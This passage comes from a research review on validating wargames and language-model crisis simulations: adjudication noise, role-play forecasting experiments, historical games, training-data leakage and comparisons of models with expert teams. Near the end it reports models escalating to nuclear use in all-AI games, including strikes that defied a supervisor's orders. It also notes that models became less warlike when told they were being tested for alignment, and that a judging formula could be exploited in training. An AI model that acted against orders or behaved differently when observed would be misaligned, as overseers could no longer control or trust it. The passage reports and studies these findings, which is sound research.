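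Outcomes changed about as often when the four models on the panel roughly agreed as when their estimates were far apart, so the panel didn't show which rulings were unreliable, although Epstein had hoped it would. The models could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. A developer who plans to discard doubtful labels therefore can't assume that panel disagreement or a model's stated confidence will identify them.

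He then checked the exercise's four published findings, each a count of the games, out of nine, in which a particular event occurred. The last column gives the lowest and highest counts across all the AI adjudicators and repeat runs.

| Event | Rulings it depends on | Games, as published | Games, under AI adjudicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future agents is adopted | 190 | 9 | 8–9 |
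| Outside investigators gain access to the lab's evidence | 76 | 3 | 2–3 |
| New agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6–9 |
| Investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 | 7–8 |

Epstein hypothesizes from four cases that findings based on few rulings are easier to overturn. The finding about new agents fits, since every repeat run changed it. But the finding with only 11 rulings changed less than the one with 15, so the number of rulings isn't the whole explanation. A result close to its threshold can change even if it is based on many rulings. Epstein seems right to treat the rule as a hypothesis.

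The study measured whether rulings were stable, not whether they were correct, because it had no answer key and no human umpires judged the same actions. The rigid formula never changes its rulings, but it bases the target on the player's own claim. A player who claims a 90% chance needs to roll only a 3 before any bonus, and a model in training could learn to exploit that. The evidence comes from one scripted exercise about an AI incident, run on the company's own software. Two judges were tested again after six weeks, during which their developers may have updated them. The results are a good reason to measure the noise floor in a nuclear crisis game, but the percentages may be quite different there.

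### Checking and reporting the rulings

The easiest check is to repeat some of the rulings. An AI judge can rule on the same moves again right away. A human umpire may remember the first ruling, so the repeat should come a few weeks later, with the original result removed from the file. If 10 of 200 independent rulings change, the noise floor is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. A second umpire should then judge the same moves, since one umpire can be consistently wrong.

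The adjudicator should write down the reason for each ruling before seeing how the players respond. Epstein notes that Weuve and colleagues recommend recording the main assumptions behind each assessment, because umpires who lose track of them end up breaking the game's rules. "The blockade failed" is much less useful than "the blockade failed because I assumed that neutral ships would ignore it". An analyst who disagrees with the assumption can change it and see which later results depend on it.

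Before publishing a finding, analysts should count the rulings behind it and test whether it holds when the doubtful ones are reversed. If a claim that blockades lead to talks disappears when two rulings are reversed, readers need to know. Epstein also suggests using fixed rules for everything a program can check, such as whether a missile was in range, and reporting how much of the final score depends on judgement. If an AI judge decides 15 of 100 points, replacing it can't change a score by more than 15 points, although it could still change the ranking of two models with similar scores.

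Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation include an adjudication statement, and most of it also applies to a wargame dataset. The statement gives the method, how far the judge may depart from the rules, the exact model and settings, and the full instructions. It also reports how often different judges agree, what a human audit found, how many rulings support each conclusion, and the noise floor. Epstein's own statement is incomplete because he didn't record the models' exact versions or settings and had no human audit. For a game with human umpires, the equivalent details are who they were, what they knew about the players' plans, and whether anyone senior could overrule them. Ugaki's game left no such record, so historians still can't say what he overruled.

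## Checking wargames against events that later happened

Stable rulings can still be wrong, so to find out whether games predict anything, researchers have to compare their results with real events whose outcome the players didn't know. The most direct tests used disputes much smaller than a war, such as strikes and takeovers. Students acted out the two sides, and researchers checked whether the students reached the same decision as the real parties.

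### Acting out real disputes

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the result because it was so different from what they believed. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

For each test, Green wrote or borrowed a short description of a real conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one the parties actually made. He chose obscure cases and usually changed the names. He also asked participants whether they recognised the case, and left out the answers of those who could identify it.

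Three groups then made forecasts from the same material. Some students read it and picked the most likely decision. Specialists in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, did the same by email, with as much time as they liked. The third group, also students, acted out the conflict, a method Green later called simulated interaction. Each student read a role and then the description, and met the others in character. In a nurses' pay dispute, two students played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, whom the two sides had to accept if they couldn't agree within 30 minutes. When the role-players reached a decision, they marked the option on the list that matched it. If time ran out, they marked what they thought would have happened.

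A forecast counted as correct if it matched the real decision. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combines the results for eight conflicts:

| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging | Game theorists | Students acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' sit-in for state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
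| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel plant investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water dispute between Iraq and Syria | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by students using their judgement, 101 by game theorists and 105 from students acting. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004), a working paper, gives 32% for students using their judgement, based on a slightly different count. Few people would have guessed the order of the results. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected the methods to be, their median answers were 50% for game theorists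 and 40% for students acting.

Repeating the role-plays helped a great deal. Their most common ending matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. This is a good argument for playing a game ten times, even on a small budget, instead of once with better players.

### The water dispute

The dispute between Iraq and Syria is the only one of the eight that was between governments, so it is the closest to a military crisis. By 1975 Syria had built a dam across the Euphrates and was filling the reservoir, which reduced the flow into Iraq. Both countries are dry, and Iraq depended on the river for almost all its water. Both were military dictatorships aligned with the Soviet Union, and their troops were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called them together to mediate.

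Green based the description on a news digest from that August and had three experts review it. Forecasters had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, whether it would bomb the dam as it had threatened, or whether Syria would release more water.

Syria released more water, and nine of the ten role-plays ended that way. Six of the eight game theorists also chose this outcome, as did about half of the students using their judgement. With only ten role-plays, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so this case can't show that role-playing predicted the outcome better than game theory. Most confrontations between states stop short of war, so someone who always predicted peace would also have been right here without thinking about the dispute at all.

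Even the scoring was open to argument. Green asked five people to rate how closely each listed option matched what happened, and most did not give any option full marks in this case. One objected that the "correct" option implied Syria would release enough water to meet Iraq's needs, which the record of the settlement doesn't state. An answer key for a crisis that has never happened is likely to be at least as hard to agree on as one for this dispute, which ended decades ago.

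### Acting helped, expertise didn't

Role-players seem to predict decisions better because they interact, not just because they think about both sides. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves in each party's role and predict its decision, without acting anything out. Students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates 31%, compared with 28% expected from guessing. Groups who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. Interaction probably helps because one person has trouble imagining a reply, the answer to that reply, and so on.

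Asking an AI model to forecast what Beijing would do is like asking a person to think about a role, while having separate models negotiate is more like having people act it out. Green's results are a reason to try having models negotiate, but they come from experiments with people, so they don't show that the method works with models.

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, sent the same eight conflicts to experts, matching cases to specialities where they could, such as labour disputes to specialists in industrial relations. The experts were right in 32% of 106 forecasts and students in 29% of 169. Experts with at least five years' experience were right slightly less often than those with less (29% against 36%), but the difference could easily be chance. *Experts who don't know they don't know*, a published comment on the study, calls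 the conclusion unsurprising and compares it with Philip Tetlock's finding that hundreds of political experts were frequently wrong over thousands of forecasts. In related experiments, experts were right more often (45%) when they had to work systematically from similar past conflicts.

The disguises probably put the experts at a disadvantage, because a specialist on Iraq can use their knowledge of its government only if they know the case is about Iraq. So the study is weak evidence against asking a regional expert about a named country. It is stronger evidence against treating experts' quick answers to anonymous scenarios as forecasts, and many crisis questions written for language models are anonymous.

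### How much weight the experiments can bear

Acting beat game theory in all eight conflicts. If each method had been equally likely to win each time, the probability of that would be 1 in 256, so luck is unlikely to explain why acting did better. The size of the result is much less certain, because eight conflicts is a small sample. If they had been a random sample of conflicts, the 95% confidence interval for acting's average accuracy would run from about 45% to 79%.

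The conflicts Green chose were not a random sample. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, a review of the earlier experiments, admits that researchers may pick past cases because the outcome surprised people, which would make expert judgement look worse than it is. Green checked whether acting helped only in the hard cases. Compared with the game theorists' forecasts, acting cut errors by 49% in the four conflicts the theorists found easiest and by 45% in the four they found hardest. That is reassuring about the conflicts he chose, but it is weak evidence about those nobody thought interesting enough to write up.

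The fixed lists of decisions also made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list after the dispute was over, when they knew which outcome it had to include. An adviser in a live crisis cannot be sure that a list of possible decisions includes the one that will be made.

The 2002 study included a sixth conflict, about whether a drug company would withdraw a dangerous product, in which the game theorists did better than the role-players, 84% to 76%. Green later dropped it because only the company's board took part, so the opposing parties never met. That is a sensible reason, but he already knew the result. Restoring the conflict would barely change the comparison, with game theorists averaging 37% over nine conflicts and role-players 63%.

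The game theorists may also not have used much game theory. Green wrote to 558 people, and the 21 who gave usable forecasts spent about 40 minutes on each case and apparently built no formal models. His results are evidence about what game theorists say when asked, which is what he set out to measure, but not about how well a proper model would do.

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) answers many of the reviewers' complaints and concludes that the study's biases mostly favoured the game theorists. But Armstrong was hardly neutral, since he had supplied four of the six cases and had told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers. Green (2002) replied to the critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* and invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work. The known follow-ups are by Green and Armstrong,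 so the evidence still comes from one small group.

Only one of the forecasts, about an American football dispute, was public before the event. The description used in the role-plays drew on reports from February 1982, before negotiations had started. Six of ten role-plays ended in a strike, and Armstrong's prediction of one appeared in the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that July. The players later went on strike for most of the season. One success proves little, but a forecast published in advance is much harder to dismiss than a match found afterwards.

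### Three famous games

Defence writers more often justify wargames with anecdotes about games that anticipated real events. The best known is about the US Naval War College, where officers between the world wars repeatedly played out a naval war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who studied there in the early 1920s and commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said afterwards that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except the kamikaze attacks.

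In the early games, the American fleet often sailed straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. Its losses and supply problems helped persuade planners that it would first have to capture islands as bases, and the Navy fought much of the real war that way. The games matched the war less well in other respects. Many officers expected a great battle between battleships to decide the war, but aircraft carriers and submarines did far more of the damage, and Japanese skill with torpedoes at night came as a shock in 1942.

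The match is harder to interpret because the Navy acted on these games. The fleet advanced from island to island partly because its officers had rehearsed doing so. Nimitz also attributed the match to many people having played the war in many different ways, and with enough versions, one will probably look right. If each of 100 different games had a 2% chance of closely resembling the real war, the chance that at least one would is about 87%. Such a set of games is excellent preparation, because a commander has seen something like most of what might happen, but it is a poor forecast unless someone could have picked out the right version beforehand.

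The Sigma games produced a more specific prediction. According to the Hoover Institution's archive record for the *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, the first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April, with three teams of about fifteen people and free adjudication. War on the Rocks reports that the game's director concluded North Vietnam could probably withstand any damage South Vietnam could then inflict through air and commando raids. The game's report warned that the strategy would need strong support from Congress and the public. The United States began sustained bombing in 1965, North Vietnam kept fighting, and American support for the war declined.

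The control team deserves most of the credit for predicting the bombing's outcome, since its members ruled on the results. Other evidence from the time supports this. The press article *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* describes a secret official study that began with doubts that bombing would make Hanoi give in, then tested the idea in a war game. In that game, a senior American general made clear he would not have yielded in North Vietnam's place. This was at least a player's decision, though he was an American guessing at Hanoi's reasoning.

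Also, only part of what the games suggested can be checked against later events. Armstrong cites the journalist David Halberstam's account, in which the officers who played found that limited bombing would fail and that no bombing at all would be better. Limited bombing did fail, but nobody can check whether no bombing would have been better, because the United States did bomb.

Few people in power acted on the warning. The Hoover Institution calls the predictions "strikingly accurate" but finds little evidence that they influenced policy. Ford, in *The US Decision To Go Big*, a history released by the CIA, blames policymakers for ignoring both intelligence estimates and game results that didn't support their enthusiasm for bombing. They were wrong about the war, but they had no record of how often such games had been right, and so no good way to tell this warning from a mistaken one.

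Crimson Contagion shows the same problem outside the military. The US Department of Health and Human Services ran this exercise in 2019, using a scenario in which travellers brought a new influenza virus from China. Officials from federal agencies, twelve states and many hospitals played their own roles. The draft report, dated that October, described confusion over which agency was in charge, states that didn't know how to request supplies, and a shortage of masks and other equipment that American factories couldn't quickly make. All of this happened again when COVID-19 arrived a few months later.

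The exercise's often-cited figure of 586,000 American deaths, which COVID-19 passed in 2021, was an assumption that the designers wrote into the scenario, not a result. The exercise also simulated influenza, for which doctors already had tests, drugs and vaccine methods. COVID-19 needed a new test, and faulty kits delayed US testing by weeks in early 2020. The White House later said it had responded to the exercise with an order to improve flu vaccines, which did not increase the supply of masks. What officials did when they tried to work together is more useful evidence for a dataset.

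### The games nobody remembers

People remember these three games because something similar happened later, which is survivorship bias. Three matches would be a remarkable record out of six games but a poor one out of 500. No one knows how many games were played, because many were secret or left only a summary.

Most wargames also show only what might happen if a particular crisis occurs, so they can't be proved wrong if it doesn't. Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange in 1983. No real exchange followed, but that doesn't count against the game, because the war it assumed never started. Such a game can still gain credit if its crisis does occur.

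Acting on a warning can prevent the events that would have shown it was right. If the government had filled its warehouses with masks in late 2019, there would have been no severe shortage, and Crimson Contagion might now look alarmist. The wargames known for predicting a crisis therefore tend to be ones that people ignored, which makes it seem that leaders never listen.

Hindsight can also make a wargame look more predictive than it was. A long after-action report contains dozens of worries, and a reader who knows what happened will notice the ones that came true. Vague warnings are the easiest to match to events, since "public support may weaken" fits nearly any long war. Even a detailed match can mislead, as with the carriers ruled sunk in Japan's rehearsal for Midway.

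The remedy is to decide before the event what counts as a match. Organisers could keep a public register of games, with a few dated predictions from each, the conditions under which each prediction applies, and its probability. For old games, a researcher could remove the dates and names from a set of reports, mix descriptions of real events with invented ones, and ask judges who don't know the history to pair each report with an event. If they pair the Sigma report with Vietnam no more often than they would by chance, the report was less specific than it now seems.

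### Models that have read the ending

Past crises have known outcomes against which to check a language model's advice, but those outcomes are usually in the model's training data. A model asked to advise President Kennedy in October 1962 may recommend a blockade because thousands of books and articles describe the blockade as a success. It might only be repeating what it has memorised, without the judgement that a person who had never heard of the crisis would need to reach the same answer. This problem is called leakage, meaning that information about the answer has reached the system being tested.

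The obvious fix is to disguise the case, and Jensen and colleagues removed identifying details when they turned past crises into questions. Cases are harder to disguise from a model than from a student because models have read about far more obscure events. A dam, two armies and a Saudi mediator may be enough to identify the Euphrates dispute. Green's own conflicts are now a bad test because his materials have been on a public website for years, and the 2005 article prints the results next to the disguised details, including the invented name "Midistan" for the country that released the water.

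Asking the model to name the case catches some cases where it remembers the outcome, but a model could have learned the outcome without being able to name its source, or could name the wrong case and still be influenced by the right one. A better check is to change a fact that should change the decision. For example, the tester could rewrite the water dispute so that the upstream country has a much stronger army and there is no mediator. If the model is still as confident that the water will flow, it is probably relying on the old story or on a general expectation of peace.

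Removing names can change answers for reasons unrelated to leakage. In 2023 the finance researchers Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin had a language model judge whether news headlines were good for a company's shares. For headlines from its training period, the model did better without the company's name, apparently because its general knowledge about the company had distracted it. The researchers had expected it to do worse, because it could no longer remember what the shares had done. So neither a drop in accuracy after disguising a crisis nor the lack of one proves whether the model was remembering.

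Testing a model on events after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, removes most of the risk that it has already read about the outcome. The tester still has to turn off web search or restrict it to pages from before the event, and check that the developer hasn't since updated the model with newer text. ForecastBench, a forecasting test launched in 2024, goes further by using only questions about events that haven't happened when the model answers.

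The main difficulty is that too few new crises occur. By the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 25 cases to show that a model with 60% accuracy beats guessing among three options, and about 195 to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50%. There aren't that many serious confrontations between states in a year, and developers would replace the model before the tester had enough cases. Smaller decisions, such as whether a government will impose a sanction or a union will strike, come up often enough, but the tester then has to argue that they resemble the large ones.

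Researchers have also trained models only on text from before a chosen year, so that later events can be used to test them. The test is valid for those models, but they are usually much smaller than the one an official would consult, so the result may not apply to the larger model.

### From strikes to nuclear crises

Armstrong recommends role-playing especially for conflicts that involve large changes and have few precedents, since experts have little experience with them. The reasoning is plausible, but the experiments don't test it well. Nurses had gone on strike and companies had fought takeovers before, so the students could draw on a general idea of how such disputes go, whereas nobody has a comparable idea of how a nuclear exchange would go.

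The exchange of demands and replies between two sides is the part most likely to carry over. The water dispute had the elements of an ultimatum, and a nuclear crisis would also include offers, refusals, face-saving and a deadline. Some evidence also suggests that role-players can reproduce how people behave under pressures the role-players don't face. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the maximum. Armstrong describes a later study in which 30 people acted out the same situation, knowing it was pretend, and 80% went to the maximum. Psychology students whom Milgram had asked to predict the figure said 1%. The role-players came much closer, but in a simulated nuclear crisis they would have to imagine millions of deaths rather than harm to one stranger in the next room.

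The advantage may shrink as the number of parties grows. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University staged mock conventions to predict an American political party's nominee. They were right in 13 of 18 contests up to 1984, but in the twelve contests with opinion polls, the students and the polls were each right eight times. A crisis over Taiwan would involve at least three governments, several allies, and military commands that might disagree with their own leaders.

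Other parts have no counterpart in Green's cases. His students didn't have to guess whether their orders would reach anyone, whether a radar warning was false, or what a damaged command network could still do. In a nuclear exchange those facts could decide the next move, and a game can only supply them from physics, technical tests or an umpire's assumptions. Success at predicting strikes would not make up for errors in these facts. Researchers could check some of them separately, for example by measuring how reliably officers read ambiguous warnings in drills.

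Correctly predicting a decision also doesn't show that the decision was wise. In the supermarket case, 75% of the role-plays matched the chain's actual decision to accept the appliance maker's plan, but Armstrong reports that the partnership went badly. A model trained on those role-plays would correctly predict the chain's decision but give the chain bad advice.

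## Comparing a model with people in the same crisis

A tester who can't wait for real events can give a model and a group of people the same briefing and the same list of options, then check whether they choose alike. Nobody has to know the right answer, so the method works even for a nuclear crisis. But it measures only how closely the model's choices match those of that particular group.

### Levels and responses

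The tester can compare levels, meaning how often people and the model choose each action, and responses, meaning how their choices change with the treatment. A model may do well on one and badly on the other. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models went to war at very different rates in the same game, but the treatments moved all four in the same direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared models with people in a survey experiment. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of those effects varied from model to model.

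Giving models and people the same briefing doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because models can react strongly to wording that most people would ignore. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, in 32 versions of a scenario. The average rating was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut it to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The sentence also changed which fact most often had the greatest influence on the ratings, from the chance of success (for 17 of the 20 models) to civilian casualties (for 12).

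Chupilkin didn't test people, but if people had averaged 15, the models would have looked more warlike than people with one wording and more peaceful with the other. A tester should therefore try several wordings and report the whole range of results.

The model's instructions also need to match the claim being tested. A model may predict that a team of officials would open fire, but recommend against it when asked for advice instead. Both answers could be reasonable, but only the prediction should be graded on how closely it matches what people did.

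### Experts and three OpenAI models

The fullest comparison so far is the US-China game by Lamparth and colleagues, which involved 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The 2024 study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

The researchers gave each model the experts' briefing and told it to simulate a human team as accurately as possible, so the study tested how well models imitate people rather than the advice they would give. Each model wrote the whole conversation of a six-person team by itself, about 1,050 words per move, and then filled in the team's form. The researchers based the simulated players on survey answers from the real ones. They ran 80 games per model, ten for each combination of treatments.

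| Comparison with the human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, chosen at a rate not significantly different | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Treatments, out of 3, with the same statistical conclusion | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one (people: 65%) | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The human teams responded to China's behaviour in move two, but not significantly to the accuracy of the AI weapon or the crew's training. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did the same, while GPT-3.5 also responded to training. Of the three models, GPT-3.5 looks closest to the human teams on levels but furthest from them on responses, so more capable models weren't reliably more like the experts.

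Some differences between the models and people persisted however the researchers set up the simulation. In move one, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. In move two, all three models were more likely to increase weapons production at home. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reserves, GPT-4 to gather domestic intelligence and GPT-4o to send special forces.

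The models also differed a lot from one another. GPT-3.5 ordered fire on Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the others. Including the president's priorities in the briefing made GPT-3.5 about 17 points more likely to open fire, even though one of those priorities is to avoid escalation. The first priority, protecting American lives, may have had more influence on its response.

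Lamparth and colleagues claim in their abstract that model responses "can be more aggressive" than people's. Payne's later summary, that models were "significantly more aggressive", overstates this. The detailed results are mixed, since the models favoured both the AI weapon and holding fire and showed no clear pattern in move two. The comparison also depends on the scoring, in which Lamparth and colleagues classed 12 of the 14 options in move two as aggressive, including foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

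### What counts as a match

"No significant difference" on 16 actions means only that the study couldn't rule out that GPT-3.5 and people chose each action at the same rate. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the rates for an action that about half the teams choose have to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If 50% of human teams and 65% of simulated teams imposed sanctions, that action would count as a match.

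With only ten human teams, a gap would have had to reach about 33 points to count as a difference, so all three models would probably have appeared to match people even more often, simply because the researchers had recruited fewer teams.

Small wargames can also miss real treatment effects. If half of the 48 teams read that the AI weapon was highly accurate, the true effect would have to be about 40 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. People may well have cared about accuracy even if the study detected no effect. When a model and a group of people both show "no effect", both tests may have been too weak to detect one.

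To claim that a model agrees with people, a tester should decide beforehand how large a difference would be acceptable, say ten percentage points, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Even if the tester ran the model often enough to know its rate almost exactly, showing agreement to within ten points would usually take more than 200 human teams.

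Comparing actions one at a time can also hide complete disagreement about plans. Suppose half the human teams combine a blockade with secret talks, and the other half do neither. A model that orders only the blockade in half its games and only the talks in the rest would order each action as often as people did, but none of its plans would match any human team's. Lamparth and colleagues partly address this by comparing whole sets of choices, and found considerable overlap between the model's and people's. But their chart compresses 21 actions into two dimensions, so teams close together on it may still have chosen quite different plans.

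### Simulated teams that rarely disagree

The simulated players' discussions were much less humanlike than their choices. Players made short statements, usually spoke once each, and hardly ever disagreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players must argue their way to an agreement didn't help. GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's, and the researchers expected more capable models to do better still.

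Writing out dialogue affected the models' decisions. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote no dialogue, they were less aggressive than people. Longer dialogue brought them closer to the human level of aggression, but made all three models select more actions than people did. The researchers chose the dialogue length for their main comparison after seeing these results, which may have made the models look slightly more human than they would in a fresh test.

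The players' personalities also seemed to have little effect on the models' choices. The researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one test and as an aggressive sociopath in another, and found no significant difference in any model's choices. With 80 games in each group, the test could have missed a gap of ten points, but real pacifists and sociopaths would surely differ by more than that. A designer who used these models to predict how a cabinet would behave would have got much the same answer whether its members were hawkish or dovish.

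Studies outside wargaming have found a similar lack of variety. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compares people's answers in social science experiments with those of a model, Socrates-DPO. The model's answers typically varied about half as much as people's, and on 28 questions it gave the same answer for everyone. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes models as acting like an "average persona" that gets typical behaviour about right but shows unusual behaviour too rarely. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) adds that a model can reproduce the effect of a treatment even when its answers vary too little.

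Simple agreement scores can reward a model for always giving the majority answer. Suppose 60% of experts would send a carrier and 40% would not. Two experts picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always sends the carrier agrees with a random expert 60% of the time, so it scores higher than another expert would, even though it never makes the choice that 40% of experts would make. In a nuclear crisis, the unusual leader may be the one who matters. If one leader in twenty would launch, a model of the average leader would never produce a launch.

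### One human committee and one AI committee

A game at George Mason University in December 2023 gave a quite different impression of GPT-4. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the single session, which adapted a Hoover Institution scenario about a crippled American destroyer near Taiwan. Nine people, many of them former officials, played a committee of deputies advising the president. GPT-4 played a second committee with the same nine roles. Staff members played China and responded to each committee separately over three turns.

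The human committee was more forceful than GPT-4. It authorised lethal force if that was the only way to reach the destroyer. When China blocked trade routes, the players remembered how the US Navy had protected tankers in the 1980s and recommended escorting merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4's responses favoured diplomacy, cyber defence and limited sanctions. Protecting service members also remained its top priority after the destroyer was safe, while the players moved on to wider aims.

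China then backed down against the human committee, but attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu in the game against GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones think the China team saw the human committee as more willing to fight. This illustrates how cautious advice could invite an attack, but is weak evidence that the people gave better advice. The China players were Americans, and the organisers had not fully separated them from the human committee's discussions. In the last turn, GPT-4 recommended preparing a rapid response near the islands, while the people had decided not to defend them.

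One session also can't show that GPT-4 is more cautious than officials. The forty-eight teams in the game by Lamparth and colleagues made many different choices, so another nine deputies at George Mason might have been more cautious than GPT-4. The model's answers were also incomplete, since in the first turn it ranked goals for only four of the nine deputies. The staff didn't ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic.

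GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian preparations and a campaign to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the human players had considered. In the debrief, the players said that they would often have adopted such ideas if a staff member or an AI had raised them. A test that scored GPT-4 on how closely it matched the players would have marked these suggestions as errors.

### Newer models and student players

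Nobody seems to have repeated Lamparth and colleagues' game with experts and with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, with graduate students at American universities. The four scenarios covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In each round, every country or organisation chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

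The models picked the same action as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time in the first round, and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Choosing at random from the available actions would match the students about 17–33% of the time, so the second-round results may be no better than guessing.

In the study by Solopova and colleagues, the students saw and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, but the prompt told the models to make the decisions for both rounds in one answer, so they had no results to respond to. Each model also played every side, while separate groups of students played theirs. These differences are a simpler explanation for the results than the one the researchers suggest, which is that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis develops.

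Even the 54% is hard to interpret, because the comparison has only one student answer for each decision and so doesn't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If the two groups would have agreed half the time, Gemini was about as close to the students as they were to one another, but if they would have agreed 90% of the time, it was much less close.

### Greenland and the records of real crises

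Past crises could provide another human comparison, since they show what leaders did when the stakes were real. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play a dispute over American pressure to acquire Greenland, with six roles, five rounds and eight possible actions. An appendix describes a plan to match these actions to categories in the International Crisis Behavior dataset and compare the models with governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015.

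The paper gives no figures from this comparison and lists the lack of a direct human baseline among its limitations, so it offers no evidence on whether the models behaved like real governments. It does report how the models responded to different wording. They chose escalatory actions 10.7% of the time in the basic scenario, 28.6% when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future.

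These figures also appear to include games that no real model played. Adl and Williams label 1,160 of their 3,615 recorded games as mock runs, which came from a stand-in program. They treat the Danish and Chinese games as exploratory for this reason, but 317 of the mock games were in English and appear to have stayed in the main analysis. The 2,572 English games contain 30 actions each, and subtracting the 23 actions that they excluded gives 77,137, exactly the size of their main sample. About one in eight games in that sample may therefore be mock runs.

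Even a completed comparison would be difficult to interpret. Real governments faced different disputes, wrote their own options and often had weeks to decide. If a model escalated more than they did, the cause could be the model, the fixed list of actions or the choice of Greenland as the dispute. As a better test, Adl and Williams recommend having policy students or experts play the same game with the same roles and eight actions.

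### When a model should resemble people

When a model stands in for someone, it should act as they would. Officials who rehearse a crisis against an AI playing Beijing want it to make the mistakes Beijing would make, because a wiser or calmer opponent could make a dangerous plan look safe. The model also needs to reproduce the range of plausible reactions, so that officials can prepare for the unlikely ones.

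A model that stands in for human players, for example to try out a new scenario before busy officials play it, has to resemble the people it replaces. The experts in the game by Lamparth and colleagues played advisers to an American president, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American perspective. A model that matched those experts perfectly might be a good substitute for an American team, but not necessarily for a Chinese one.

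When a model serves as an adviser, the quality of its advice matters more than its resemblance to what officials would have said. Experts disagree, so a model can't match them all. They can also be wrong as a group, as when the specialists in Green and Armstrong's study predicted decisions little better than chance. Agreement between a model and experts is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the model has learned from many of the same books and articles. If those sources all overstate how quickly a blockade works, the experts and the model will probably repeat the error.

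There is still a reasonable argument for wanting an adviser to resemble experts when nobody can check the advice against outcomes. Trained officials are at least a familiar standard, and a model that departs from them could be making a mistake that no human would make. This justifies investigating large differences, but not training them away before anyone has looked at the model's reasons, since some may be ideas that the officials would welcome, as happened at George Mason.

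Jaffer and Jones suggest a more direct test of an adviser, in which two human committees play the same crisis and only one has an AI assistant. The test would need many pairs of committees, for the same statistical reasons as before. The tester could also add a few deliberately bad recommendations to the assistant's advice and count how many the committees accept.

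## Testing models in games where every player is an AI

When models play every side, testers don't need to recruit people and can run the same crisis hundreds of times within hours. They can also see how models react to each other's moves, which single-question tests like the one by Jensen and colleagues can't show.

Rivera and colleagues first found that models escalate in such games. They had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 test of twelve later models, including GPT-4o and o1, which found similar behaviour as well as nuclear strikes that defied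 a supervisor's orders.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Models went much further in Payne's tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. One side led a technologically advanced power with weaker conventional forces, and the other led a power with stronger conventional forces whose leader the briefing called unpredictable. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

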